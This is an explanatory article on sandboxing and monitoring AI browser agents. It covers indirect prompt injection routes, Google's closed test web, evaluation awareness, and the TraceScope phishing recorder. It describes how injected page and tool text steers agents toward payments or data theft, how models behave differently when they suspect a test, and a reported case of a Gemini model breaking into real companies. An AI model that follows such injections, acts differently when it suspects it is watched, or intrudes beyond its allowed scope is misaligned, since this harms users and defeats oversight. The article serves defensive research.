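# Sandboxing AI agents that browse untrusted websites: isolation, telemetry and what can be observed from outside the agent

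## How a browsing agent works and where it can be watched

A browser agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read web pages and click, type and navigate. People use these agents to compare prices, fill in forms and book flights. The agent can act on what it reads in pages written by strangers, sometimes in a browser where its user is already logged in to an email or bank account. A hostile page is one built or altered to make a visiting agent or browser act against its user.

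To see what an agent does on an untrusted page, researchers and companies run it in a disposable sandbox, an isolated environment that they start from a clean image for one run and then destroy. Meanwhile, other software collects telemetry, which is an automatic record of events such as network requests, started processes and opened files. Telemetry is good for detecting events, but attributing them is much harder. Attribution means establishing which process, model message and input an event came from, and whose model produced it. Much of the difficulty comes from how browser agents work.

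### One step of the loop

The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model observations, carries out its tool calls (structured requests for an action) and keeps a log. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop of observing and acting that runs until the agent finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the developer documentation for connecting its Claude models to a browser, describes one such loop. A user types a request to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns two tool calls, one to navigate to the address and one to read the page, each with its own identifier. The harness then directs the browser to the address. The browser downloads the page, runs its scripts and builds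 the document object model (DOM), its working tree of the page's elements.

Next the harness converts the page into a form the model can read. In Anthropic's example, it writes out the accessibility tree, the simplified outline that browsers keep for screen readers, as lines of text, such as a link "Getting started" tagged ref_2 and a button "Search" tagged ref_4. It returns this text to the model with the identifier of the call that requested it. The model can then respond with a click on ref_2. The harness looks up the element with that tag and makes the browser click it, and the next round begins.

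Other harnesses send the model a screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop for developers in which the model receives a screenshot, returns clicks and keystrokes, and gets a new screenshot after the harness performs them. Jiang and colleagues also include hybrids, which pair the text with a screenshot. The choice of format affects what a hostile page can get across to the model. White text on a white background is invisible in a screenshot but usually present in the accessibility tree, and a comment in the page's source code appears in neither.

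A single message from the model can also produce several events in the browser. In the sample code that Google publishes for its Gemini models, the typing command makes the harness click on the field, select and delete its contents, type the new text and, if the model has set an option, press Enter. On many pages, Enter submits the form. A log of browser events alone will therefore include a click and a deletion that don't appear in any message from the model.

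The model runs on the provider's machines, but where the browser and the harness run varies. With Anthropic's tool, both belong to the developer, and the provider receives page content only as tool results sent by the harness. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes agents that run in the cloud from local ones, which are browser extensions or whole browsers. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announces an in-between form, an agent browser inside a desktop application that is separate from the user's own browser. Whoever controls the machine running the browser can record nearly everything that happens there, whereas an outsider observing the provider sees only the requests it receives and the messages it returns.

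Even the request differs somewhat from what the model reads. Anthropic's servers convert the harness's report on open tabs into their own text before the model receives it. They also run classifiers on page text and screenshots. When a classifier flags suspected manipulation, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers have to contact Anthropic to turn this off. So when a log shows Claude declining to follow a hostile page, a classifier that the developer's records don't cover may be partly responsible.

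### What a hostile page can attack

The older target is the browser's code. A page delivers markup, images, fonts and scripts, and a bug in the browser code that processes them can let the page's author run programs on the visitor's machine. This attack doesn't depend on a language model, so a human using the same browser would be just as exposed.

In indirect prompt injection, a newer kind of attack, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, hoping the model will follow them as if the user had given them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party text in one stretch of natural language, without reliably marking where one ends and the other begins. During such an attack, the page renders correctly, the click is ordinary and the resulting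 request is well formed, so security tools that look for malfunctions have little to detect. The injection can also appear on a site that isn't malicious. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists third-party frames and user reviews among the places where an injection can sit, and calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" to it.

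Two less obvious weaknesses between the browser and the model are bugs in the harness and the delay before the agent acts. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reports a critical flaw in the open-source agent Browser Use that compromised the project's only security mechanism. The delay matters because a model may take seconds to choose an action, and the page can change in that time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can slide over the spot that the agent has already decided to click. In their notation, s_c is the state of the page when the agent looked, s_u is its state when the action arrives, and Bind(a, s) is the element that action a refers to in state s. The vulnerability exists when s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u), meaning that the page has changed and the same action now has a different target. They tested ten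 open-source agents and found the problem to be widespread. This complicates attribution, because a harmful click may follow from a sensible message.

In April 2026 Google published a scan for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had a Gemini model sort the hits by intent and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries towards a particular business, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of malicious cases aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The researchers describe most of what they saw as unsophisticated. The scan did not cover most social media, which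 Common Crawl leaves out.

Khodayari and colleagues provide the missing counts, though for a different slice of the same archive. Among 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, spread across only 285 hosts. One template appeared on 1,463 pages at just two hosts. With so few injections on so few hosts, a single site operator who pastes one line into every page could considerably change a percentage such as Google's. The 32% is therefore weak evidence of more attackers.

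About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, including some found through two other search services, were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments, metadata and response headers. A crawler that feeds raw source code to a model would pick these up, but an agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree would miss most of them. When the researchers gave found injections to 13 models with a request to summarise the page, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. These results come from crude, mass-produced text and a task without clicks, so they have little bearing on pages written for a particular agent. Such pages exist. The security company Forcepoint found one with a fully specified PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions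 for agents that can pay, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### Kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in what the program inside still shares with the host machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program uses system calls to ask the kernel to do things such as open a file or a network connection, and a bug in how the kernel handles those calls can let the program escape the sandbox.

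| Isolation | What the program inside has to itself | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Browser process | Its own memory and reduced rights | The host's kernel and the rest of the browser, which holds cookies and logins |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel, which answers its system calls directly |
| gVisor | A container's view, plus a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and answers its system calls | The host's kernel, through the smaller set of calls that gVisor itself makes |
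| microVM | A complete kernel of its own on virtual hardware | The processor and the hypervisor, the layer that divides one machine into several |

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly enough to be used for a single run, and it gives the strongest separation of the four. The vendors' starter kits provide weaker separation. Anthropic's reference set-up for desktop control, described in *Computer use tool*, runs in a Docker container, and Google and OpenAI also offer Docker examples. OpenAI also advises starting the browser with no environment variables, because they often hold passwords and access keys that a compromised browser could read.

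These measures protect the host from malicious code, but they don't protect the model from hostile text, which leaves the sandbox as a normal tool result. The model's reply then comes back as a normal command. Parker points out that an agent that can read one logged-in site and write to another effectively bypasses Site Isolation, Chrome's practice of keeping different websites in separate processes, without breaching any process boundary. For defending against injection, what the sandbox contains, such as logged-in accounts, matters more than how strongly it is isolated. Anthropic recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges when a task requires a login.

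Destroying the sandbox after a run removes whatever the page left behind, including cookies, downloaded files and any program that got in. The next run then starts from the same state, so a tester can repeat a visit many times and compare the runs. Destroying the sandbox does not undo effects outside it. A submitted form stays submitted, and the page text and screenshots that the harness sent to the provider fall under the provider's retention rules. The website's server may also keep a record of the visit, since it receives the sandbox's network address. Logs need to be copied out of the sandbox before it is destroyed, preferably while the run is still going, because a program that has taken over the sandbox can alter any record stored there.

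### Where to record

The trajectory is the harness's log of the model's stated reasoning, its actions and the results returned to it. It is the only record that contains the model's words. In Anthropic's format, each result includes the identifier of the call it answers, so results can be matched exactly to requests. Google's Gemini 3 models attach an "intent" field to each action, which might say, for example, that a click is meant to select the search box. This field records the reason the model gave, which may not be what produced the action. The trajectory also includes any errors in what the harness reports, such as a recorded click on one element when an advertisement received the click.

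One layer down, the harness can collect browser events through the automation interface, including page loads, script errors and requests. Anthropic's optional network log records the method, address, status, content type and timing of each request, but only from the moment the automation software attached to the tab, so an empty log does not prove that the tab made no requests. Anthropic also warns that the page controls what appears in these entries. A hostile page can therefore insert text into the investigator's evidence, and into the model's context if the harness passes the log on.

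An interception proxy can sit between the browser and the network. If the browser is configured to trust the proxy's certificate, the proxy decrypts and records web requests, and can also answer or change them. It captures traffic even when the harness has not queried the browser about it, and a page's script cannot edit its log. However, the proxy cannot determine why the browser sent a request.

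The lowest recording point is the kernel. On Linux, eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel after checking them, and monitoring tools use it to record which process opened which file, started which program or connected to which address. These records can reveal a browser launching a command shell. Stronger isolation hides much of this detail from the host. With gVisor, a recorder on the host sees mostly gVisor's own system calls, and with a microVM it sees a single process that runs the whole virtual machine. Capturing the detail requires recording inside the guest system, where successful malware could reach the recorder.

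### Two submissions to one host

In an invented example of how these records fit together, a shopper asks a browser agent to summarise the product page of an electric kettle. The proxy's log then contains two form submissions to the same unknown host, one about a second after the page loaded and one eighteen seconds later. Both carry the same cookie and browser identification. The page's script made the first, as it would have for any visitor. The agent triggered the second by clicking a button marked "Full specifications".

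The identity of the sending process does not distinguish the two requests. Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome and many agents, normally sends web requests for all its tabs through one network process, so the kernel records the same process for both. A request from a command-line program would be more informative, because an agent summarizing a product has no reason to start one.

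Tracing each submission to the model message that led to it requires both the trajectory and the browser events. The first submission was sent before the model had received any text from the page, so nothing the model read there can have caused it, although the model's earlier call to open the address did lead to it. The second was sent a few milliseconds after the harness carried out a click. The timing is good evidence that the click caused the submission, but not proof, because the request carries no tool-call identifier and a script can wait for a click and send its own request at that moment. A record of which element received the click, and which script or form started the request, would help.

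Even if investigators can link a click to the model message that ordered it, they still have to find out which input caused that message. The model's input included the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, the button's label and perhaps a line in a customer review telling AI assistants to press the button before summarising. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) presents an agent design, INTACT, that records which party created or modified each page element. This record would show that the line came from a reviewer and not from the shop. It would not establish that the line had any effect, since the model might have pressed the button simply to open the specifications and write a better summary. The direct test is to repeat the visit many times with and without the line and compare how often the agent clicks. This test assumes that the model does not behave differently because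 the visit looks like a test (evaluation awareness) and that the server does not send suspected scanners a harmless page (cloaking).

The last question is whose model the agent used. An investigator who owns the harness can find the model's name in its log. Someone with only network records may see a connection to a provider's servers, which identifies the company at best, but not the model version or the customer's account. One agent can also contain several models. Parker describes a planning model in Chrome whose proposed actions go to a separate model for approval, and Wang and colleagues mention agents that hand parts of a task to specialised sub-agents. The operator of the unknown host that received the kettle forms has even less evidence, since two submissions from what looks like one ordinary browser give no reason to suspect that a model was involved in either.

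## Google's closed copy of the web for testing Chrome's agent

To repeat the kettle visit with and without the suspicious line, a tester has to edit the page and keep everything else on it the same between runs, which isn't possible on a real shop's site. In November 2026 Chrome's security team described a private imitation of the web where it is possible, which the team calls the "mirror dimension". The team uses it to test auto browse, the Chrome mode in which an agent visits sites and fills in forms for the user.

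Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* gives two reasons for keeping these tests off the public web. Training and evaluating the agent takes thousands of actions on hundreds of sites, and real sites keep changing. The agent can also change data on a site, so its mistakes on a real one can do harm. Google also requires that nothing from one run carry over into the next. A real shop's server would still have the order from the previous run, but a tester who also controls the shop can reset both it and the browser.

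### One request

In Google's example, a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and help download the latest episode of a podcast before a flight. The user gives no address, so the model supplies YouTube's real one and calls for the browser to open it. The browser is headless Chrome (Chrome without a visible window), running in a gVisor sandbox, which puts a second kernel between the browser and the host.

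Normally Chrome would look up YouTube's server in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and connect to it. The sandbox instead captures the connection and sends it to an interception proxy on the same system. Nothing reaches external DNS servers or the public internet.

The proxy now has to impersonate YouTube. On a secure connection, a server presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority. Chrome follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate that it trusts. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key. Chrome would refuse the page if the proxy presented YouTube's genuine certificate, because the proxy doesn't have that key, or if it presented one it had signed itself, because that certificate wouldn't lead to a trusted root. These checks are meant to catch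 anyone between the user and the site, which is where the proxy sits. Falling back to an unencrypted connection would not help much, since Chrome labels such pages "Not Secure".

Google solves this by installing its own root certificate in the sandboxed Chrome at startup. When a connection for YouTube arrives, the proxy creates a certificate for that name, with a chain of signatures that ends at the installed root. Chrome accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request and returns a page from the synthetic YouTube, while the browser still shows the real address. An attacker on a café's network can't do this to ordinary users, because adding a root certificate requires administrative control of their device.

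This arrangement also lets the tester record what a hijacked agent sends, because the proxy logs anything the agent submits in a form. If the attack tells the agent to send data to an unknown host, the tester runs that host too and can keep its server log.

### Building the sites

The closed web contains only the sites that someone has built for it. Its size is unclear, because Google mentions thousands of simulated websites at the start of its account and hundreds of interactive pages later. The collection includes shops, marketplaces for local services, social media feeds and recipe sites.

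Language models build the sites from a person's description of the user journeys to test, such as buying something with a coupon. A research agent turns the description into a specification. For a shop, this might call for catalogue filters, a cart that keeps its contents, a check on coupon codes and a checkout in several steps. The research agent can also draft images for the interface. A builder agent writes the code, and critic agents test the result for script errors, forms that accept invalid input, wrong accessibility labels and layouts that break at some screen sizes.

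The critics work on the running site through Chrome DevTools for Agents, a set of tools that lets a model take screenshots, click, type and move between pages. They report problems, the builder changes the code and the critics check again. In Google's demonstration video, one fix introduces a new problem, which the critics have to catch in the next round.

These checks establish that a site works, but it is harder to establish that it resembles the sites people visit, and some of the checks may make it less realistic. Many real pages have missing labels and failing scripts, and an advertisement that slides under a click, as Jiang and colleagues described on the Forbes homepage, is a normal part of commercial browsing. An agent that does well on pages that critics have cleaned up could do worse on messier ones. The builder could add late advertisements and broken labels on purpose, but somebody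 would have to think of each kind of flaw first.

### Placing an attack

Because Google controls the server, it can put an injected instruction anywhere in a page and at any step of a task. The places differ in who sees them:

| Where the instruction goes | What the user sees | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | The text, unless the page hides it | Through the accessibility tree, and through a screenshot if visible |
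| Image | The image, though faint lettering may escape notice | Through a screenshot |
| Accessibility label | Usually nothing | Through the accessibility tree |
| Tool description or result | Usually nothing | Directly, as text from a tool that the site offers |

Public tests had already included attacks through accessibility labels. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for attacking agents under controlled conditions, models an attacker who buys advertising space and hides instructions in a banner's accessibility labels or a pop-up's content. Neither the site's owner nor the user is malicious in this scenario. The paper tests these attacks on agents that read the accessibility tree, using 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and 192 on a mock shop.

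Tools are a newer route for malicious instructions to reach an agent. WebMCP, a protocol that Google (2026) documents for Chrome developers, lets a website offer an agent structured functions, so the agent might call a search function instead of typing into a search box. Google's (2026) security guidance for the protocol describes two ways to abuse it. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description, which the model reads when choosing what to call. A legitimate site can also return a result containing someone else's text, such as a user comment with an instruction in it. A test that covers only the visible page would miss both kinds of attack.

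Testers can also choose when the attack appears. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reports that the instruction can arrive long after the first page, and that engineers can change content while the agent moves between pages. An agent comparing two phones could read several harmless pages and encounter the attack only at the checkout, where following it would cost money.

### How many attacks, and how many succeed

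A security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand. The automated system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many, according to Mediasat, a media and technology news site. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the manual figure covers attacks that the engineer has also tested, whereas Amar Ujala describes the automated output as candidates for tests. The variants may also be so similar that a thousand of them test only a few weaknesses.

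Google has published no attack success rate. The Indian news site Live Hindustan reports that the company did not disclose how often its AI passed or failed. The article wrongly credits hackers with a change that Google's engineers made, but Mediasat's detailed account contains no rate either.

Google very probably measures how often attacks on Chrome's agent succeed. In December 2025 it announced an earlier system for automated attacks on the agent, which generated malicious sites in a sandbox. SecurityWeek reported that the system prioritised defences against injections in advertisements and user-generated content. The Russian magazine Xakep, in *Google добавляет новую защиту для агентного ИИ в Chrome* (2025), adds that engineers immediately saw what percentage of attacks succeeded and shipped fixes through Chrome's automatic updates. Outsiders therefore know how fast Google can generate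 attacks, but not whether auto browse resists them or is improving.

Even if 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n. A thousand similar variants would justify less confidence because they are not independent.

An agent may also fail to press a dangerous button simply because it can't work the page, which isn't a successful defence. *Harness Matters* (2026) therefore pairs each attack with a harmless task that requires the same kind of interaction, and counts a defence only if the agent completes the harmless task but fails to carry out the attack. It reports the attack success rate alongside a defence success rate and a task completion rate. Google could easily make the same comparison, since it can serve any page without its attack.

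### When the model suspects a test

All of these rates apply to real use only if the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would for a real user. An agent that suspects it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently, and Google designed much of the mirror dimension with this problem in mind.

Google intercepts requests to real web addresses instead of putting every synthetic site under one test domain, which would have been the simplest design. Its example of a test-domain address contains the words "fake-sandbox-sites", with YouTube's name further along. A request for a podcast would never lead a model to this address, so the user's prompt would have to include it. In Google's trials, prompts of this kind led models to identify the task as a possible test. Intercepting the real address avoids both the odd domain and the odd prompt. Static or half-finished sites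 also revealed the test, which is one reason the synthetic shops have carts that keep their contents.

Mediasat reports that engineers originally selected an attack by adding a parameter to the page's address, and that models often detected this additional clue and inferred that they were in a test. The engineers moved the attack's identifier into a request header, which carries technical information sent with a web request. The synthetic site's server reads the header and inserts the matching attack into the page. A model normally receives the page's address but not the request headers.

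Models often identify other benchmarks as tests, which suggests that this effort is worthwhile. *WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues) examined 4,608 trajectories from six models on four public prompt injection benchmarks, including DoomArena. When asked what a trajectory was for, the models classed more than half on every benchmark as evaluations. That question invites suspicion, and the result means little unless we know how often the same models would call a real browsing session a test. On three of the benchmarks, however, models also raised the possibility without being asked.

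Their experiment is better evidence. Adding a statement that the task was an evaluation lowered the attack success rate on DoomArena by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated statement of the same length did not lower it, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. Attacks on the six models in DoomArena ordinarily succeeded 22.3% of the time, so if the experiment started near that rate, the statement prevented about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An agent can therefore look much safer than it is when its model recognises that it is being tested.

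The same researchers built a set of 50 more realistic tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time. The whole increase can't be attributed to lower awareness, because the researchers also made the attacks more challenging. But the gap suggests that a success rate means little without a description of the attacks, and this would apply to any figure Google published.

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily be more careful. If it believes nothing is real, it may do things it would otherwise refuse. Mediasat mentions a hacking group, Aur0ra, that kept telling the coding agent Cursor that its malicious operations were only a simulation. Suspicion can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the model and the task, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the result.

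Google also can't easily show that it has removed every clue that the model is in a test. The synthetic YouTube may contain videos that don't fit what the model learned about a channel in training, and a crude injection can itself look like part of a test. Searching the trajectories for remarks about being in a test detects awareness only when it appears in the model's output. Li and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate attacked trajectories from safe ones. Similar probes might help detect unstated test awareness, though that is a different task from detecting attacks. They require access to the model's internals, which Google has for Gemini but an outside tester of Chrome doesn't. Li and colleagues want benchmark results to routinely include awareness rates.

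### From a request to its cause

The mirror dimension makes the problem of the two kettle submissions easier, but the proxy alone still can't distinguish a script's request from one caused by the agent's click. The header with the attack's identifier doesn't help, because it identifies the test case, not what caused the request.

Engineers can read every script on a test site because their own system built it. They can also load the page in the same Chrome with no agent attached, and any request that still appears must come from the page or the browser. If a script waits for a click, they can click and see what the page sends. On a site they don't control, the server might respond differently the second time.

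Testing whether the injected line caused the click means comparing many runs with and without it. If the agent presses "Full specifications" in 60 of 100 runs with the line and 45 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Even 200 runs would only just distinguish that effect from chance. The estimate also can't show whether the line caused a particular click. If the line never discourages a click, about 45 of the 60 clicks would have happened anyway, and the proxy's log doesn't show which ones. It is much easier to attribute an action that no ordinary task involves, such as sending a password to a strange host, because the rate without the attack is close to zero.

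A refusal can be just as hard to trace, because auto browse has several layers of defence. Google trains the planning model on known attacks and uses "spotlighting", which directs the model to prefer user and system instructions over those on the page. A classifier checks pages for injections while the model plans. The separate model that approves actions, called the User Alignment Critic, receives information about the proposed action but not the untrusted page, and can make the planner try again or hand control back to the user. Origin Sets limit which sites the agent may interact with. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking site or makes a payment.

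If an attack fails, any of these layers may be responsible. Google can inspect each layer's log, or switch the layers off one at a time and repeat the run. An outsider testing the finished browser would mostly see that the payment did not go through. The request for confirmation also complicates scoring, because an attack that gets that far has fooled the agent but succeeds only if a person clicks "yes".

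### A closed web or a live one

The case for testing agents on a closed copy of the web has become stronger since Google started testing them. In May 2026 a Gemini model with network access broke into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity exercises, as the Argentine broadcaster C5N reports in *Google creó una Internet paralela*. Google has not linked the mirror dimension, its closed copy of the web, to that incident. Every connection there ends at a local proxy, so the same mistake would damage only synthetic companies, provided that the sandbox holds and the agent has no other route out.

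Google's engineers expect isolated environments like theirs to become the baseline for research on agent security, and they say the design could extend to coding agents. Installing one root certificate in Chrome would not be enough for a coding agent, because it runs command-line programs, many of which keep their own lists of trusted certificates. The test environment would also need working imitations of the services that supply the packages the agent downloads.

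A closed web contains only what its builders put there. It works well for testing a known attack, such as checking whether a fix stopped it or whether moving it from the page text to a label makes it more effective, but it is poor at finding attacks that neither the engineers nor their models have thought of. Cloaking doesn't occur unless somebody programs it, and no outside advertisers or commenters change the pages. A live phishing site may check a visitor's network address, require the visitor to solve a puzzle or disappear within hours. To record how such a site treats an agent, a tester has to let the agent connect to it.

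## TraceScope: recording an agent's visits to live phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a bank, a delivery company or another trusted party to get visitors to hand over passwords, card numbers or money. Researchers at Texas A&M University built TraceScope, which sends an agent to suspected phishing pages on the live web and records each visit. This agent operates the browser under an invented identity. A second agent never visits the page and decides from the recordings alone whether it is phishing (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, *TraceScope*, 2026).

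TraceScope tests the page rather than the agent. The researchers instruct the agent to type its made-up password into any login form, because this can reveal where the page sends passwords. A test of the agent would count the same action as a failure. For example, *CredLeakBench* (2026) gives agents sensitive account information and measures whether they release it to the wrong recipient and whether they still complete legitimate tasks.

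An agent that can recognise a scam when asked about it may still fall for one during a shopping task. *ScamWorld* (2026) therefore tests agents on the same websites twice, first with an ordinary request and then by asking whether the site is legitimate. The security company Zscaler tested different models on the same two hostile sites. On one site, 4 of 26 models made a fraudulent payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. TraceScope's recording methods would suit any of these tests if the tester also keeps the harness's log.

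### One visit

In Zhang and colleagues' example, an email claims that a streaming service couldn't process a payment and asks the customer to update their billing details. The visiting agent's prompt contains this message and the details of "Bob Alice", including a username, password, address and card number. The agent may use only these details, may not upload files, and must refuse any request from a site to open an application. The prompt doesn't instruct the agent to judge whether the page looks suspicious.

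The browser runs with a visible window on a full Linux desktop, because many sites block headless browsers. The desktop runs in a disposable container, and a separate watchdog program kills the session if it hangs or runs out of time. In the configuration used for the cost analysis, each visit could last at most 60 seconds.

Three recorders run in the background. The first produces an HTTP Archive (HAR), a file that lists each web request with its time, address, headers and content, along with the server's response. If Bob Alice's password appears in a request, the investigator can see which host received it. A simple search will miss the password if the page's script encrypts it first. Zhang and colleagues describe the HAR as full-packet capture, but the format holds web requests, not packets. The HAR would not show a connection that a malicious download opened outside the browser.

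The second recorder makes a video of the whole desktop by copying the display buffer, the memory that holds the picture on the screen. The video includes the address bar and anything else the browser or operating system draws outside the page, such as a pop-up asking to open an application. Page snapshots taken through the browser would be simpler, but they leave these out. Some phishing pages draw a fake browser window with a fake address inside the page, and the video shows the real address above it.

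The third recorder intercepts the agent's mouse and keyboard commands. It saves screenshots with a marker where the agent clicked and a box where it typed, and logs these actions. TraceScope calls this the "cognitive trace" and presents it as an explanation of why an action occurred, but coordinates and keystrokes show only what the agent did.

### Putting the records on one clock

The recorders run independently, so TraceScope aligns their timestamps by setting a common zero, T₀, at the first network handshake and expressing every later event as seconds after T₀. When the judging agent queries a time t, the software returns the video frame at t and all web requests within 0.5 seconds of t. This is meant to keep the agent from linking a login pop-up to a request from another point in the visit.

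The method works only if T₀ marks the same moment in every record. If the video started 0.3 seconds late and nobody corrected for it, every frame would be off by that much, more than half the allowance on either side. Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure for the remaining error.

Even perfect clocks can leave the cause of an event open. Suppose that an agent visits a fake parcel-tracking page, and the records contain the following:

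| Seconds after T₀ | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.40 | Input log | The agent clicks "Continue" |
| 12.52 | HAR | The browser sends a request to an unknown host |
| 12.64 | HAR | The response arrives |
| 12.70 | Video | A login form appears |

The judging agent would receive the same material under three different explanations, because all four events fall within half a second of the click. The most obvious is that the click caused the request and the response contained the form. But the page's script might have set a timer when the page loaded that ran out just after the click, in which case the button could do nothing. Or the click might have uncovered a form that was already in the page, while an advertising script sent an unrelated request.

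The order of events can rule out some explanations. If the response had arrived at 12.80, after the form appeared, it could not have supplied the form. The HAR also includes the response's content, so an investigator can look for the form there. Finding it would link the request to the form, but would not show that the click caused the request.

On their closed copy of the web, Google's engineers can reload a page without clicking to check whether the click caused an event. The same test may be inconclusive on a live phishing site. The half-second window can also miss a real effect of the click. If the button plays a three-second animation before the browser sends a request, a query about the click won't return that request.

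### A judge that never visits the page

The judging agent has three read-only tools, which fetch web requests, screenshots and saved page files. It works through a checklist of 7 to 14 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, it checks whether the page captures typed input and whether data went to an attacker's server. For each item, the agent answers "confirmed", "suspicious" or "not observed", gives its confidence and cites the supporting record. Another model turns the results into a report for security staff.

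The judge can't click or load anything, so its investigation can't change what happens on the page. Zhang and colleagues say this eliminates the observer effect, but that goes too far because the server can still react to the visiting agent. Separating the judge from the visiting agent does let a second reviewer judge the same visit after the page has disappeared. This would be just as useful when testing an agent, where two people may disagree about whether a click was a mistake.

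The drawback is that the judge can't go back for more evidence. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) instead uses a single agent that fetches pages, inspects screenshots and follows suspicious links until it can decide. The separation also doesn't keep hostile text away from the judge. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) found that instructions placed in phishing pages could mislead models from four companies when the models judged those pages.

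A citation doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either. In one sample report, TraceScope correctly flags a fake login page for the French telecoms company Orange, hosted on a GoDaddy subdomain. The network record shows the password going to a second address, and the report says it may have gone from there into the attacker's GoDaddy account. The report recommends blocking both addresses, but the second appears to belong to GoDaddy's service for handling form messages, so blocking it could break forms on legitimate sites. The report also recommends changing the visitor's password, even though the visitor was invented. The evidence shows where the password went but doesn't identify who collected it.

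### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of phishing pages that set off an alarm. If TP is the number of phishing pages that the detector flags, FP the number of harmless pages it flags and FN the number of phishing pages it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Judging a detector requires both precision and recall, because flagging every page gives perfect recall but poor precision, and flagging only one obvious fake gives perfect precision but almost no recall.

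Zhang and colleagues tested TraceScope on 708 reachable addresses, 241 phishing and 467 benign. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall was 0.78, which works out to about 200 alarms, 12 of them false, and about 53 missed phishing pages.

The precision figure depends on the share of pages that are phishing. About a third of the test pages were, which is plausible for a queue of links that someone has already found suspicious. If only 1% were phishing and TraceScope's error rates stayed the same, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The researchers accordingly present it as a tool for examining suspicious links, not for filtering all web traffic.

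The recall figure probably overstates the system's performance, because the 708 addresses were left from an original 1,000. The researchers excluded 236 reachable addresses that no longer showed the reported content and another 56 where a standard automated browser captured only a loading screen. These exclusions were applied equally to every detector, but they removed 290 of 531 phishing addresses and only 2 of 469 benign ones. Many of the phishing pages had no doubt been suspended, but a server that shows harmless content to suspected scanners would look the same, so the exclusions may have removed some of the hardest cases.

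The researchers compared TraceScope with three earlier detectors, Phishpedia, PhishIntention and PhishVLM, which work from a page's address, source code and one screenshot. PhishVLM had the best recall of the three, at 0.25. TraceScope did especially well on pages that asked for something other than a password, such as access to a cryptocurrency wallet. It found all 12 such pages that the researchers had labelled, while none of the older detectors found more than one.

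The results offer little evidence that TraceScope's performance comes from its agent's ability to click. TraceScope detected two of the 12 pages hidden behind puzzles and similar barriers, the same number as Phishpedia. Its agent once answered "7 + 7" with "77", and some servers responded to correct answers with another puzzle.

Most of the improvement on the labelled pages came from ordinary imitations of known brands, where TraceScope found 56 of 76 and PhishVLM found 24. TraceScope differs from the older detectors in its browser, records, models and checklist, so we can't tell from this comparison how much interacting with the page helped. A better test would give TraceScope's judge only the single screenshot and source code that the other detectors received. Zhang and colleagues say they are still working on broader ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time.

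### Sites that turn the sandbox away

The researchers ran a second test from 20 January to 3 February. TraceScope started from web addresses that email security analysts had forwarded from their daily work, although the researchers describe the test as one on real phishing emails. Of the 111 addresses, 40 were offline by the time TraceScope tried them. The other 71 led to 46 phishing pages and 25 benign ones. TraceScope flagged 30 of the phishing pages and two of the benign ones, giving a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.94.

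Eighteen of the 71 active sites blocked the standard automated browser that the older detectors used, either by returning errors such as "403 Forbidden" or by not responding. They opened normally for people and for TraceScope's browser, but a conventional crawler would have listed them as offline. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this also happens on a larger scale, citing a study of 15.7 million reported phishing addresses in which 61.1% returned errors or timed out. However, 71 sites are too few to estimate how many of those addresses were really active.

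A refusal is not evidence of phishing, because many legitimate sites also block automated visitors. The reported scores imply that 12 of the 18 sites were phishing and 6 were benign, about a quarter of each group.

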